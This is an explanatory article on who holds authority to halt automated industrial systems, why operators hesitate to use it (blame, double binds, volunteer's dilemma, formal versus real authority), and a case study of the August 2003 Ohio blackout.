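# Authority to Halt Automated Systems, and Why Operators Hesitate to Use It

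## What authority to halt is and who holds it

Halt authority is an organisation's advance permission to stop a system or process without asking anyone first. Reactor operators, grid controllers, car workers, drilling crews and the engineers who run large websites have it. In a typical case, an operator in a chemical plant sees one gauge on a vessel climb towards the pressure limit while a second gauge stays normal. Either the pressure is really rising or the first gauge is faulty, and checking the gauge will take ten minutes. If the operator shuts the process down now, the company will lose the batch and most of a day's output. If the operator waits and the pressure is real, the vessel may burst.

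Some operators in this position wait too long, and there are two broad explanations. They may have doubted that they really had the right to stop the system, or expected to be punished for using it. Or they may not have understood what was happening. A company that believes the first explanation will rewrite its policies and protect people who stop the system, while one that believes the second will spend its money on instruments and training.

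### Three arrangements

Organisations give the authority to one named holder, to any person present, or to an automatic device with a human as backup.

The authority to halt a system usually belongs to whoever fills a certain post on that shift. A grid operator must match generation to demand from second to second. When generation falls short and no other option is left, the operator sheds load, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. ERCOT (2025), which runs most of the Texas grid, lets the system operator on duty do this "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel". In a nuclear plant, the rapid shutdown of a reactor is called a trip or scram. At one American reactor, the shift supervisor was responsible for safe operation and, according to *Inspection Report No. 50-333/94-13 Response* (1994), had "the authority to initiate actions to meet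 this responsibility". In software, the usual halt is a rollback, in which engineers return the software or its configuration to the last version that worked. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, recommends putting one person in charge of the response to an outage, whatever that person's normal rank. This incident commander holds every role not handed to someone else, and only the operations team may change the system.

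Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known case of giving everyone present the authority to halt work. A worker who spots a defect pulls the andon cord, and the line runs on to a fixed position, where it stops only if the problem is still unsolved, as Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains. Toyota UK's *Andon* justifies the policy by treating every worker as an expert in his or her own field. On offshore oil and gas platforms, the same arrangement is called stop-work authority. In US waters, the federal regulation *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, published on eCFR, requires companies to let all personnel, including contractors, stop work "without fear of reprisal" when they see an imminent danger. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey it immediately.

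Automatic halts predate car factories and reactors. Toyota traces its practice to an 1896 power loom that stopped when a thread broke. In a reactor, sensors for pressure, water level and other conditions feed a protection system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a design in which two separate channels must trip before the reactor scrams, so one bad sensor does not shut down the plant. Power grids have relays that shed load when frequency or voltage drops too far.

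The human backup is there because the device can fail. On 22 and 25 February 1983 the protection system at Salem Unit 1, a reactor in New Jersey, sent a trip signal and both trip breakers failed to open. Operators tripped the reactor by hand on each occasion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, put the failures down to badly maintained relays that had worn out. ("ATWS" is the industry's abbreviation for an upset in which the reactor should scram and does not.)

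Most industries mix these arrangements. A Toyota line has both self-stopping machines and a cord. Offshore, any worker may stop a job, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" over the facility may let it resume, and that person must record the decision in writing. The stricter rule for restarting makes sense because a mistaken restart puts the crew back in danger, while a mistaken stop usually delays the work.

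### Why organisations grant the authority in advance

Asking for permission to halt takes time, and the person who gets the call usually knows less than the caller. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained that an experienced operator keeps a running picture of the process, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings, and that this picture takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. A manager who is called at home hasn't had that time, and a proper briefing could use up all the time available.

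However, Bainbridge's argument is weaker for highly automated plants. An operator who only monitors an automatic system does not build up a mental picture of the plant's state either, and so must act on minimal information when something goes wrong. Authority granted in advance saves this operator the time it takes to ask permission, but it does not improve their understanding of the plant.

People at a central control point are sometimes better informed than the person on the spot. In a power grid, for example, no single utility can see the whole system. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, published by MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America, describes how regional and local operators share the work of load shedding. A regional control centre models the affected area in real time, works out how many megawatts must be shed and tells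 each utility its share. The utility's operators then choose the circuits and cut them. The regional centre should decide the amount because its staff can see the wider area, and local operators who made up their own figures could do damage.

Some rule-makers want operators' authority to act put in writing and kept close at hand, because an operator in an emergency has no time to look up who may do what. WECC's *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority*, a Mexican grid standard, requires written procedures stating that operators may shed load without higher approval, and a job description within easy reach in the control room. Under the US Department of Energy's guidance in *Authority To Operate Equipment*, operators take immediate safety actions and then promptly inform their supervisors.

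American reactor rules go further and let operators depart from the terms of the plant's licence in an emergency, when they must do so immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously work as well. The NRC has clarified that at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, though newer reactor rules in the eCFR let some plants leave the approval to a "generally licensed reactor operator". Both work in the control room, so the crew need not wait for an executive.

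### The four intervals

The delay before a halt has four parts. Noticing lasts from the start of the trouble until someone sees a sign of it. Understanding lasts until that person realizes the sign means danger. Deciding lasts until someone resolves to stop the system, including any time spent getting permission. Carrying out the halt lasts until the system has stopped.

Suppose a cooling pump begins to fail at 14:00 and the plant stops at 14:20. At least four sequences of events could explain those times.

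| What happened (invented example) | Noticing | Understanding | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm was one of forty on the screen, and the operator saw it at 14:16 | 16 min | 2 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| The operator saw the alarm at 14:01 and took until 14:18 to rule out a faulty sensor | 1 min | 17 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| The operator knew by 14:03 that the pump was failing and waited until 14:19 for a manager to agree | 1 min | 2 min | 16 min | 1 min |
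| The operator ordered the stop at 14:04, and a jammed valve kept the plant running | 1 min | 2 min | 1 min | 16 min |

A clearer right to stop would have saved about 15 minutes for the operator who waited for the manager, but almost no time for the other three. So an accident report that establishes only that the crew took twenty minutes to shut down gives no evidence of whether a lack of authority caused the delay. The report also needs to record what the operator knew and when.

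Even with a good record, it is hard to tell whether an operator delayed because they did not yet understand the problem or because they understood it but hesitated to halt the system. An operator who dreads the blame for an unnecessary shutdown may keep asking for more readings, and the log will list this as twenty minutes of diagnosis. An operator who phones a manager may appear to be seeking permission but only want a second opinion on the gauge. The best clue is whether the operator received new information before the halt. The operator was probably waiting for permission if they stopped the plant as soon as the manager agreed, with no change in the readings. If they stopped it when a second sensor confirmed the first, they were probably still trying to understand the problem, though a bolder person might have acted on one sensor.

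Automation tends to lengthen the early intervals. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Until then, an operator with full authority to stop the process may see no reason on the screen to do so.

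### Authority on paper and authority in practice

An authority gap exists when a person's power to stop a system differs in practice from what it is on paper, or when nobody clearly holds that power. ABS Group's *Responsibility/Authority Issue*, part of the consultancy's guide to finding the root causes of accidents, gives a small example of the second case. A plant had to check the air flow in an exhaust stack at fixed intervals, but it went past the time limit because the operations and maintenance departments each thought the checks were the other's job. The same confusion over a shutdown would be much more serious.

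Who holds authority can become unclear during a handover, so Google's engineers recommend that an outgoing incident commander say, "You're now the incident commander, okay?", and stay on the call until the other person firmly accepts. The offshore rules similarly require that everyone on a facility know who holds ultimate work authority, including when it passes to someone else. When a drilling rig is attached to a platform, the company must name one person with ultimate authority over both.

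Authority that exists on paper but not in practice is harder to detect, because the paperwork looks fine. A contractor may have a written right to stop the job and still expect to lose the next contract for using it. The phrase "without fear of reprisal" is meant to address this worry, but a company can copy it into a manual without changing what happens to people who stop work. A related problem is the authority–responsibility double bind, in which a person is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to take the actions they think necessary.

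The scope of the right can also leave people unsure whether they have it. The offshore rule obliges companies to grant stop-work authority for an "imminent risk or danger", which it defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Many companies may grant more than that. But a worker who has only the legal minimum and sees an odd pressure reading cannot know whether the rule applies without first judging whether the danger is imminent. The two explanations for delay then overlap, because a worker who is unsure about the machine is also unsure about the right to stop it.

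### False stops, missed stops and the harm a halt can do

A false stop is a halt that turns out to be unnecessary. For example, on 3 August 1979, a voltage spike on a second protection channel during a test tripped Unit 4 of the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida at full power (NRC, *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4*, 1979). A missed stop is a failure to halt when halting would have prevented harm. Each person's stopping threshold is the probability of serious harm at which they decide to halt. A lower threshold means fewer missed stops but more false ones.

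False stops are easier to see in records than missed stops. A company sees the lost output from every false stop, but it sees a missed stop only if harm follows. Otherwise, the ignored warning may leave no record. A timely halt can even look like a false stop, because the accident it prevented never happened.

A false stop can do harm as well as lose money, so stopping whenever in doubt is not always safe. Load shedding leaves people without heating, lifts or medical equipment at home. Stopping a crane mid-lift leaves the load in the air, so the offshore rules make the person in charge of the work responsible for stopping it in an orderly and safe manner.

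Shutting down a reactor also makes demands on its equipment. The NRC once examined whether a plant with a broken safety system should shut down, as its operating rules required, or keep running. Shutting down can itself cause a loss of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. The plant would then need its emergency cooling while part of it was out of order. If the plant keeps running, the risk is that a loss of feedwater happens by chance before the repair is done. The NRC's data showed 39 losses of feedwater in 66 plant-years, a rate it gave as 0.58 a year. For a three-day repair, the chance is about 0.5 per cent (0.58 × 3/365). If shutting down is more likely than this to cause a loss of feedwater, then on this measure alone the plant is safer running. This comparison applies to planned shutdowns with known faults, and is not an argument against a scram when the reactor itself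 is in trouble.

Some halts fail to stop the harm. In a fictional outage that Google's engineers use for teaching, the on-call engineer rolls the servers back to the previous release, but the service keeps failing.

Some processes have no safe resting state. Bainbridge's example was an aircraft in flight, which the crew has to stabilise and cannot just switch off. She thought a machine should handle shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Where the process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

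## Theory: why a person who may stop still waits

A company and its operator can agree on the chance of an accident and still disagree about whether to halt the system, because they have different things to lose. Calculating each side's stopping threshold, the chance of an accident above which it would prefer to halt, shows how much the two thresholds can differ.

### The company's threshold and the operator's

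Suppose a halt costs the company an amount C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if it is real. Write p for the probability that the danger is real. Halting costs C for certain, while carrying on costs pL on average. The company does better to halt when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L

The operator pays neither C nor L. What the operator risks is blame, which could mean anything from an awkward interview to the loss of a career. Call the blame F for a false stop and M for a missed one. An operator who halts gets F only if there was no danger, so the average cost is (1 − p)F. An operator who carries on risks pM. Halting is better for the operator when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

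p > F/(F + M)

In an invented example, a halt costs the company 1 million and an accident costs 100 million, so the company's threshold for halting is 1%. The operator expects one unit of blame for a false stop and three for a missed one, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If the probability of danger is 10%, carrying on costs the company an average of 10 million, ten times the cost of a halt. But the operator expects 0.9 units of blame for halting and only 0.3 for carrying on, which is a personal reason to wait.

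The operator waits even though this company punishes a missed stop three times as heavily as a false one. The company would have to punish a missed stop 99 times as heavily as a false one to bring the operator's threshold down to 1%.

The gap between the thresholds causes a delay. Suppose the danger is real and the evidence doubles the odds of danger every two minutes. Odds are the probability that the danger is real divided by the probability that it is not, so 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Going from 1% to 25% multiplies the odds by 33, which takes slightly more than five doublings, or just over ten minutes.

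| Minutes since the company's threshold | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% |

The operator therefore halts about ten minutes later than the company would want. If the company halves F, the blame for a false stop, it saves one doubling, or two minutes. If it buys instruments that let the odds double every minute instead of every two, it saves five minutes. Saving five minutes by reducing F alone would require cutting it to about a sixth of its current value. Halving F saves more time when evidence arrives more slowly, such as an hour if the odds double only once an hour.

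### What the calculation assumes

Both formulas assume that a halt always prevents the loss. If a halt works only half the time, the company's threshold doubles to 2%. The company must also put a price on everything it might lose, including lives, and engineers cannot measure what that price should be. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) calls such questions "trans-scientific," Alvin Weinberg's word, because they are partly moral and political.

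The operator's formula assumes that nobody blames the operator for a justified halt. If the company treats every halt as a false stop, the operator bears F each time, and the threshold becomes F/M, or 33% in the example.

Operators care about more than blame. Most would hate to see a colleague hurt, and those on an oil platform could die in the accident themselves. These motives add to M and lower the threshold. The calculation therefore fits best where an accident would mostly cost money or harm people whom the operator will never meet.

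Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the operator must either halt now or carry on for good. Often a few more minutes will bring better information. Suppose a second sensor will settle the question in two minutes. Waiting saves the company the cost of a halt if there is no danger, but a real danger may strike before the sensor reports. If h is the chance that it does, waiting is cheaper on average when

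h < (1 − p)C / p(L − C)

With the invented costs and a 5% probability of danger, the company should wait for the second sensor if h is below about 19%. At a 25% probability of danger, the limit drops to 3%. So an operator may be right to wait even when the probability of danger is above the company's 1% threshold, and an investigator cannot assume that every such delay comes from fear of blame. Waiting is useful only if the second sensor's reading could change the operator's decision.

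### The double bind

The calculation also assumes that the operator can halt the system. An operator in an authority–responsibility double bind may be unable to, yet is still held responsible for the outcome. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes two ways organisations create this situation.

One approach is to insist on strict procedures. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures. At a plant Hirschhorn studied, managers told staff to follow them exactly, but the procedures did not cover every situation and contradicted each other in places. Staff were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure and the change caused trouble, but also if they followed a bad procedure. Those who always waited for permission to depart from one fell badly behind with their work.

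The other way is to install a machine that gives advice. Woods and his co-authors had in mind the expert systems of their time, which asked the operator for readings and then produced a diagnosis. Because the machine controlled the reasoning, it had taken over much of the authority, even if its makers called the output "advice". Suppose such a system recommends keeping a pump running. The operator can err by stopping the pump when the advice is good, by keeping it running when the advice is bad, or by rightly distrusting the advice but then choosing a poor remedy. In his talk slides *When AI Agents Misbehave*, Woods (2025) warned that the consequences grow as people delegate more authority to more capable software.

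Either stopping the system or waiting can look like an error in hindsight. The operator decides from uncertain readings, but the people who judge the decision know how it turned out. Woods and Cook report in *Perspectives on Human Error* that, in experiments, people tend to judge the same action more harshly after a bad result.

As a remedy, Woods and colleagues cite a principle Billings set out in 1991 that people who remain responsible for safe operation must keep effective authority over it. By this standard, an operator whose job description grants authority to halt a system still lacks effective authority if the control software can refuse the command or the procedure forbids a halt at that step. The evidence that separating authority from responsibility does harm was thin in 1994, and Woods and colleagues called it "limited but consistent".

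A double bind can leave the stopping threshold unchanged. If the company doubles the blame for both false and missed stops, F/(F + M) stays at 25%, but the operator has a stronger reason to hand the decision to someone else. Suppose that, in the invented example, phoning a manager brings the operator 0.3 units of blame and passes on the rest. Phoning is the operator's best choice when the probability of danger is between 10% and 70%. If F and M both double, the range widens to between 5% and 85%. An operator in a double bind may therefore take time to call for permission that the written rules do not require.

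### Giving up production to reduce risk

Some people hesitate to stop even though nobody disputes their authority. Woods et al. give the example of a de-iced airliner waiting in a queue to take off. The de-icing fluid loses its effect with time. The pilots can leave the queue to have the aircraft de-iced again, but they then have to rejoin it. In several crashes, the crew had accepted too long a delay and ice contributed to the failed take-off. De-icing aircraft closer to the runway would make the safe choice easier without giving pilots any new authority.

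Woods later developed the idea of a sacrifice judgement, a decision to give up production to reduce risk. Under pressure, people usually accept more risk to protect production. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) uses the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example. NASA's managers faced deadlines and budget pressures every day, while safety was a long-term goal that they could neglect for a while without visible harm. They put off safety tasks to meet production targets, and each decision reduced the margin of safety a little. Because information about the risks was scattered across departments, they did not see how small the margin had become.

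This process has two opposing effects on the threshold for halting. A tight schedule makes a halt more expensive and less welcome, so operators demand stronger evidence before they stop. But thinner margins also make serious harm more likely. Woods's summary is that "safety investments are most important when least affordable".

He also suggests that an organisation's safety staff feel bold enough to hold up production just after an accident, but give in to production pressure again as the memory fades. If he is right, workers should halt most readily in the months after an accident and less readily as the years pass.

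An operator cannot fix this alone, because only senior managers can decide how much output the company is willing to lose. Woods wants a safety group with its own funding, independent enough to question senior managers but close enough to daily work to know what is going on. He admits these requirements conflict. He also warns against a group that can only pour "cold water" on production and cannot help line managers who ask how to reduce a risk while still meeting their targets.

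The notes to an episode of the podcast Counter Errorism describe a smaller case that Woods likes to use. A little water leaked into an astronaut's suit during a spacewalk, and people at NASA explained the leak away. On a later spacewalk, an astronaut nearly drowned. Woods's "justified sacrifice" would have been slowing the work down to investigate the first leak.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a different account of why the right to decide may give someone little control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects whose merits neither knows at first, and each can spend effort on finding out. The boss may overrule the subordinate, but a boss who has learned nothing will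 approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing without information would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

The same reasoning applies to a manager and an operator who must choose a response to an alarm. In another invented example, the operator understands the alarm in 80% of cases and the manager in 30%, independently of each other.

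| Who understands the alarm | Share of cases | If the manager holds the formal right | If the operator holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24% | Manager decides | Operator decides |
| Operator only | 56% | Manager approves the operator's proposal | Operator decides |
| Manager only | 6% | Manager decides | Operator takes the manager's advice |
| Neither | 14% | Plant keeps running | Plant keeps running |

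Moving the formal right from the manager to the operator changes who actually decides in only 24% of cases, and even then the result changes only if the two disagree. When neither understands the alarm, it does not matter who holds the right, and only a standing rule to halt when in doubt would stop the plant.

The table treats knowledge as fixed, but the main result of Aghion and Tirole's model is that the right to decide affects how much people learn. A subordinate who expects the boss to interfere has less reason to study the problem. Giving the subordinate a right that the boss cannot take back encourages the subordinate to learn more, but the boss gives up control. If this holds in a control room, a firm right to halt may also shorten the time operators need to understand an alarm, because those who expect to make the decision will have prepared for it.

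Fear of being overruled can also stop people from sharing what they know. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's may keep quiet, because a well-informed boss is more likely to interfere. A subordinate who trusts the boss has more reason to speak up. An operator who expects a manager to put output first may therefore delay reporting an odd reading.

Time pressure, by contrast, makes managers less likely to interfere. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with little time investigates only briefly and is more likely to approve the subordinate's proposal. An overloaded boss also leaves more decisions to subordinates. So managers will probably interfere most when trouble develops slowly during office hours, because they are nearby and have time to form their own view.

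The model has limits as a theory of emergencies. It is about choosing business projects, the subordinate is not punished for a choice that turns out badly, and in its basic version asking the boss takes no time.

### When everyone may stop

Giving everyone present the right to stop the system avoids the phone call but creates another problem. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which the whole group benefits if at least one member accepts a personal loss. Suppose n workers all see the same danger. Anyone who pulls the cord loses c, and everyone gains b, which is larger than c, if at least one person pulls it. Each worker would rather pull the cord than have the accident, but would prefer somebody else to do it.

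Let q be the probability that any one worker does nothing. A worker who pulls the cord gets b − c. A worker who waits gets b unless all the others wait too, which has probability q^(n−1), so waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If all the workers behave alike and choose at random, the two options must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one. That gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The probability that nobody acts is q^n, which works out as

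(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If pulling the cord costs a tenth of what it gains each worker, the results are as follows.

| Workers who see the danger | Chance that a given worker acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 10%. *Let George Do It* gives the same general result, but adds that many large groups find ways round such problems. Each worker can expect b − c, the same as a lone worker would get by pulling the cord, so the workers gain nothing from each other's presence.

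With ten workers, halving what a worker loses by acting (c) cuts the chance that nobody acts from 8% to less than 4%. Doubling b has the same effect, which fits the finding in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* that people are more likely to act when inaction would do more damage.

Another remedy is to give the job to one named person, who then cannot leave it to someone else. But that person may miss the danger. If each worker notices it only 60% of the time, independently of the others, one named person would fail to act in 40% of cases. A group of ten would fail in only about 8%, because workers who notice the danger know that others may have missed it, and so act more readily. With these numbers, naming one person is better only if that person notices the danger and acts more than 92% of the time.

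The game also leaves out talking and timing. Diekmann's players all choose once, at the same time, whereas a real crew can look around, ask a question and pull the cord a minute later. In practice, sharing the right to stop may therefore delay a halt rather than prevent it, because each person gives the others a little time to act first.

### Delays that need no theory of incentives

All these theories assume that somebody suspects the danger and has a reason not to act. But in many accidents, the operator may not have understood what was happening.

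Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe a patient who needed urgent surgery for a blood clot in the arm and also showed signs of heart failure. The patient had too little fluid in the blood vessels, because high blood sugar and an earlier drug had drained it from the body. The anaesthetist apparently believed there was too much, as there often is in heart failure. After the anaesthetist gave medicine for very high blood pressure, the upper reading fell from about 200 to 90 in ten minutes. The patient had a heart attack at some point during the treatment, but survived. The anaesthetist's decisions can be explained without fear of blame, since many of them were reasonable responses to the readings.

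Cook and Woods sort the influences on such decisions into knowledge, attention and trade-offs between goals. Incentives fall mainly under trade-offs. Woods and Cook add that people usually act sensibly given what they know and what they are trying to achieve. An operator who puts the probability of danger at 0.5% will keep the plant running even when applying the company's own 1% threshold for stopping, and a promise not to punish false stops will not change that decision. That operator needs a clearer display, better training or a colleague who sees the problem differently.

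However, incentives can affect what people understand. According to Woods, the early signs of trouble are always uncertain, and people can easily explain them away. Skilled weather forecasters set aside time to chase small discrepancies, most of which turn out to be unimportant, while less skilled ones let other demands take up that time. If a company treats such checks as wasted time, its operators will notice less. The company's priorities will then be part of the cause of their delay, even though it will look like a failure of understanding.

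### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree about which people will hesitate and what would help them.

| Explanation | Who should hesitate most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | People whose employer punishes false stops | Protecting people who halt |
| Double bind | People under rigid procedures or machine advice | Authority to depart from the procedure or overrule the machine |
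| Sacrifice judgement | Crews behind schedule, long after the last accident | Managers who accept lost output in advance |
| Formal and real authority | Operators with a well-informed manager close by who wants something different | A right that the manager cannot override, and better information for operators |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Members of a large group who have all seen the danger | One named person, or a lower cost of acting |
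| Poor understanding | People facing an unfamiliar or hidden fault | Better instruments and training |

Counting false stops as well as missed ones can help show whether operators hesitate because they fear blame or because they don't understand what the system is doing. If a company protects people who halt, and they become willing to do so on weaker evidence, it should see fewer missed stops but more false ones. Better instruments can reduce both, because operators can more easily tell a real danger from a faulty reading. If neither number changes after the company promises protection, either blame was not the obstacle or the workers did not believe the promise.

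How operators respond to a manager's consent can also help distinguish the theories. An operator who fears blame will want consent even from a manager who knows nothing about the fault, because the manager then shares responsibility. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed operator has no reason to follow an uninformed manager. So if operators halt as soon as any manager agrees, whatever the manager knows, fear of blame is the better explanation.

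The easiest way to test the volunteer's dilemma is to change the number of people who can see the danger. If the dilemma explains the hesitation, a worker should act faster alone than in a group. Fear of punishment by itself would not produce this difference, unless the company also punishes people less when they are in a group.

Investigators rarely get such clean comparisons from an accident, and hindsight biases the ones they do get. Woods and Cook report that people who know the outcome overestimate what others knew beforehand. An investigator may therefore conclude that an operator saw the danger and failed to act, when the operator had not yet understood it. This error leads investigators to overestimate how often operators delay because their authority is unclear or because stopping has negative consequences.

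## Accident reports from power grids: Ohio in 2003 and Texas in 2021

Grid control rooms record their telephone calls, which helps investigators avoid judging operators in hindsight. After the blackout of 14 August 2003, investigators could use the recordings to find out what operators in Ohio believed at each point in the afternoon. Cutting off power to customers around Cleveland and Akron could have contained the failure. The operators had the authority to do this but never used it, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In Texas in February 2021, operators used the same kind of authority on a far larger scale.

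### How operators cut off customers

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a utility short of power first calls on customers who have agreed by contract to use less, then appeals to the public and lowers the voltage. Its operators shed load, or cut customers off, only after taking these steps. They start with customers on interruptible contracts, then move to firm customers, whose contracts promise a continuous supply.

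The utility's operators carry out the order, whether it comes from their own control room or from the regional coordinator. Each circuit leaves its substation through a breaker, which is a large switch, and opening the breaker blacks out every building on the circuit. If the breaker has a remote-control link, an operator can open it from a desk. Otherwise somebody has to go to the substation. In a long emergency, the utility reconnects one group of customers and cuts off another, so that nobody goes without power for too long.

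An overloaded power line is harder to fix than a shortage of generation. In a shortage, cutting off customers almost anywhere on the grid helps restore the balance. To relieve a line, operators have to know which line is overloaded and cut off customers whose power comes through it. FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, had designed its plan for cutting off customers mainly for shortages. Few of its breakers could be operated remotely, and the plan relied on calling staff out to switch groups of customers on and off. The company had no automatic scheme that could shed the load instead.

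### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy's control room lost its alarms at 14:14, when the software that produced them got stuck. Nothing on the screens showed the failure, and from then on the operators could lose a line without knowing it. The company's computer staff responded to a server failure at 14:54 and had the main server running again by 15:08. They neither checked whether the alarms had come back nor told the operators that anything had been wrong.

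Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the main lines supplying the area failed. Each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and none was carrying more than its emergency rating. As each line failed, its power shifted to the remaining lines, including smaller ones that could not carry it.

People outside FirstEnergy's control room kept phoning to report trouble. They worked for American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility; PJM, the coordinator of the region next door; and MISO, FirstEnergy's own regional coordinator.

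| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software fails | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP trips and reconnects | AEP rings at 14:32, but the operators see no sign of it |
| 15:05 | First main line fails | Nobody notices |
| 15:32 | Second main line fails | Power plants report voltage spikes, and an operator suspects "somebody else's problem" |
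| 15:41 | Third main line fails | At 15:42, an operator tells the computer staff that something is "seriously sick" |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | The Sammis–Star line is overloaded | PJM rings to warn them, but the operators cannot confirm it and suspect AEP's grid |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips | Nobody has shed any load |

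After the Sammis–Star line tripped, the operators could no longer stop the failure by shedding load. Within about six minutes, the north-eastern grid broke into separate islands.

The Task Force used a computer model to estimate the effect of an earlier cut. Shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% of its rating to 101%. It would also have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% of normal to 95.9%, just above the 95% that the investigators considered the minimum for the area. They concluded that a cut of this size before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), who told reporters that the outage would then have been "a local Ohio problem".

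The investigators also modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW before the third line failed at 15:41. These might not have saved the third line, which had already touched a tree twice that afternoon, but in the model they kept Sammis–Star in service. Waiting another 25 minutes therefore increased the necessary cut by at least half.

Even the larger cut is small compared with the blackout, which took out 61,800 MW. Measured only in megawatts, the ratio of the loss from halting to the loss it prevents is 1,500/61,800, or about 2.4%. By the formula for the company's threshold, shedding load was worthwhile once the chance of a blackout on this scale passed 2.4%. This figure is rough because it ignores how long each outage would have lasted. It also counts everyone's losses, and many of the people who lost power, such as those in Ontario, were not FirstEnergy's customers. A company that considered only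 its own customers would have set a higher threshold.

### Where the hour went

Operators had almost exactly an hour to shed load. In the investigators' model, the grid stayed within its limits until the first main line failed at 15:05:41. After that, losing one more line or the Perry nuclear plant could have overloaded other lines. NERC, the industry body that sets operating standards for the North American grid, required FirstEnergy to restore a safe margin within 30 minutes.

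The operators did not know for the first 36 minutes of that hour that their own grid was failing, so the 30-minute limit passed before they knew it applied. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, more than 90 minutes passed between the alarm failure and the first suspicion of it. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time, so their absence was a clue, though a hard one to notice.

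The operators spent the remaining 24 minutes trying to understand the problem. By 15:45 they knew that a third line was out and that their computers were unreliable. They discussed fully restarting the computer system, which would have restored the alarms, but decided against it because they thought the grid was precarious and did not want to lose their remaining displays during the restart. At 15:56 they still attributed the trouble to AEP, saying "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

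In the Task Force's account of those minutes, nobody at FirstEnergy proposes or forbids shedding load, so there is no decision whose timing could be measured. Shedding load would also have been slow. When PJM's staff warned FirstEnergy that Sammis–Star was overloaded, ten minutes remained, and FirstEnergy would have had to cut 1,500 MW with few breakers that its operators could open remotely.

### How much reluctance can explain

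NERC's policies gave FirstEnergy's operators both the authority and the duty to shed load when a line was overloaded, and the company had written procedures for overloads and low voltage that included cutting off firm customers. The Task Force concluded that the operators did not follow these procedures because for most of the afternoon they did not know they might need to. It treated their failure to act as a result of the other causes, such as the lost alarms. NERC reached the same conclusion, saying that the lack of awareness "precluded" corrective action.

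People interviewed after a disaster may prefer to say that they did not know than to admit that they hesitated. The recordings are better evidence, because an operator who tells a caller at the time that the fault must be somewhere else is unlikely to be inventing an excuse for a blackout that has not happened yet. AEP's staff, who had no reason to protect FirstEnergy, also dismissed a correct reading when they decided at 15:20 to treat data from one of their substations as a "fluke".

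Reluctance could still have played a part after 15:45. By then the shift supervisor believed the system was failing, and he told his manager so without declaring an emergency. He may have hoped the manager would make the decision for him, as the theory of the double bind would predict. But he may equally have been passing on bad news, and there is no sign that he asked for permission to shed load or waited for an answer. He also had other reasons not to act, since he did not know where the problem was and FirstEnergy had given its operators no simulator training or other formal preparation for emergencies.

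So reluctance can explain at most about 20 minutes of the hour, and there is no direct evidence that it played a part even then. A promise of protection from blame would have made no difference in the first 36 minutes, because the operators saw no danger that would have given them a reason to act.

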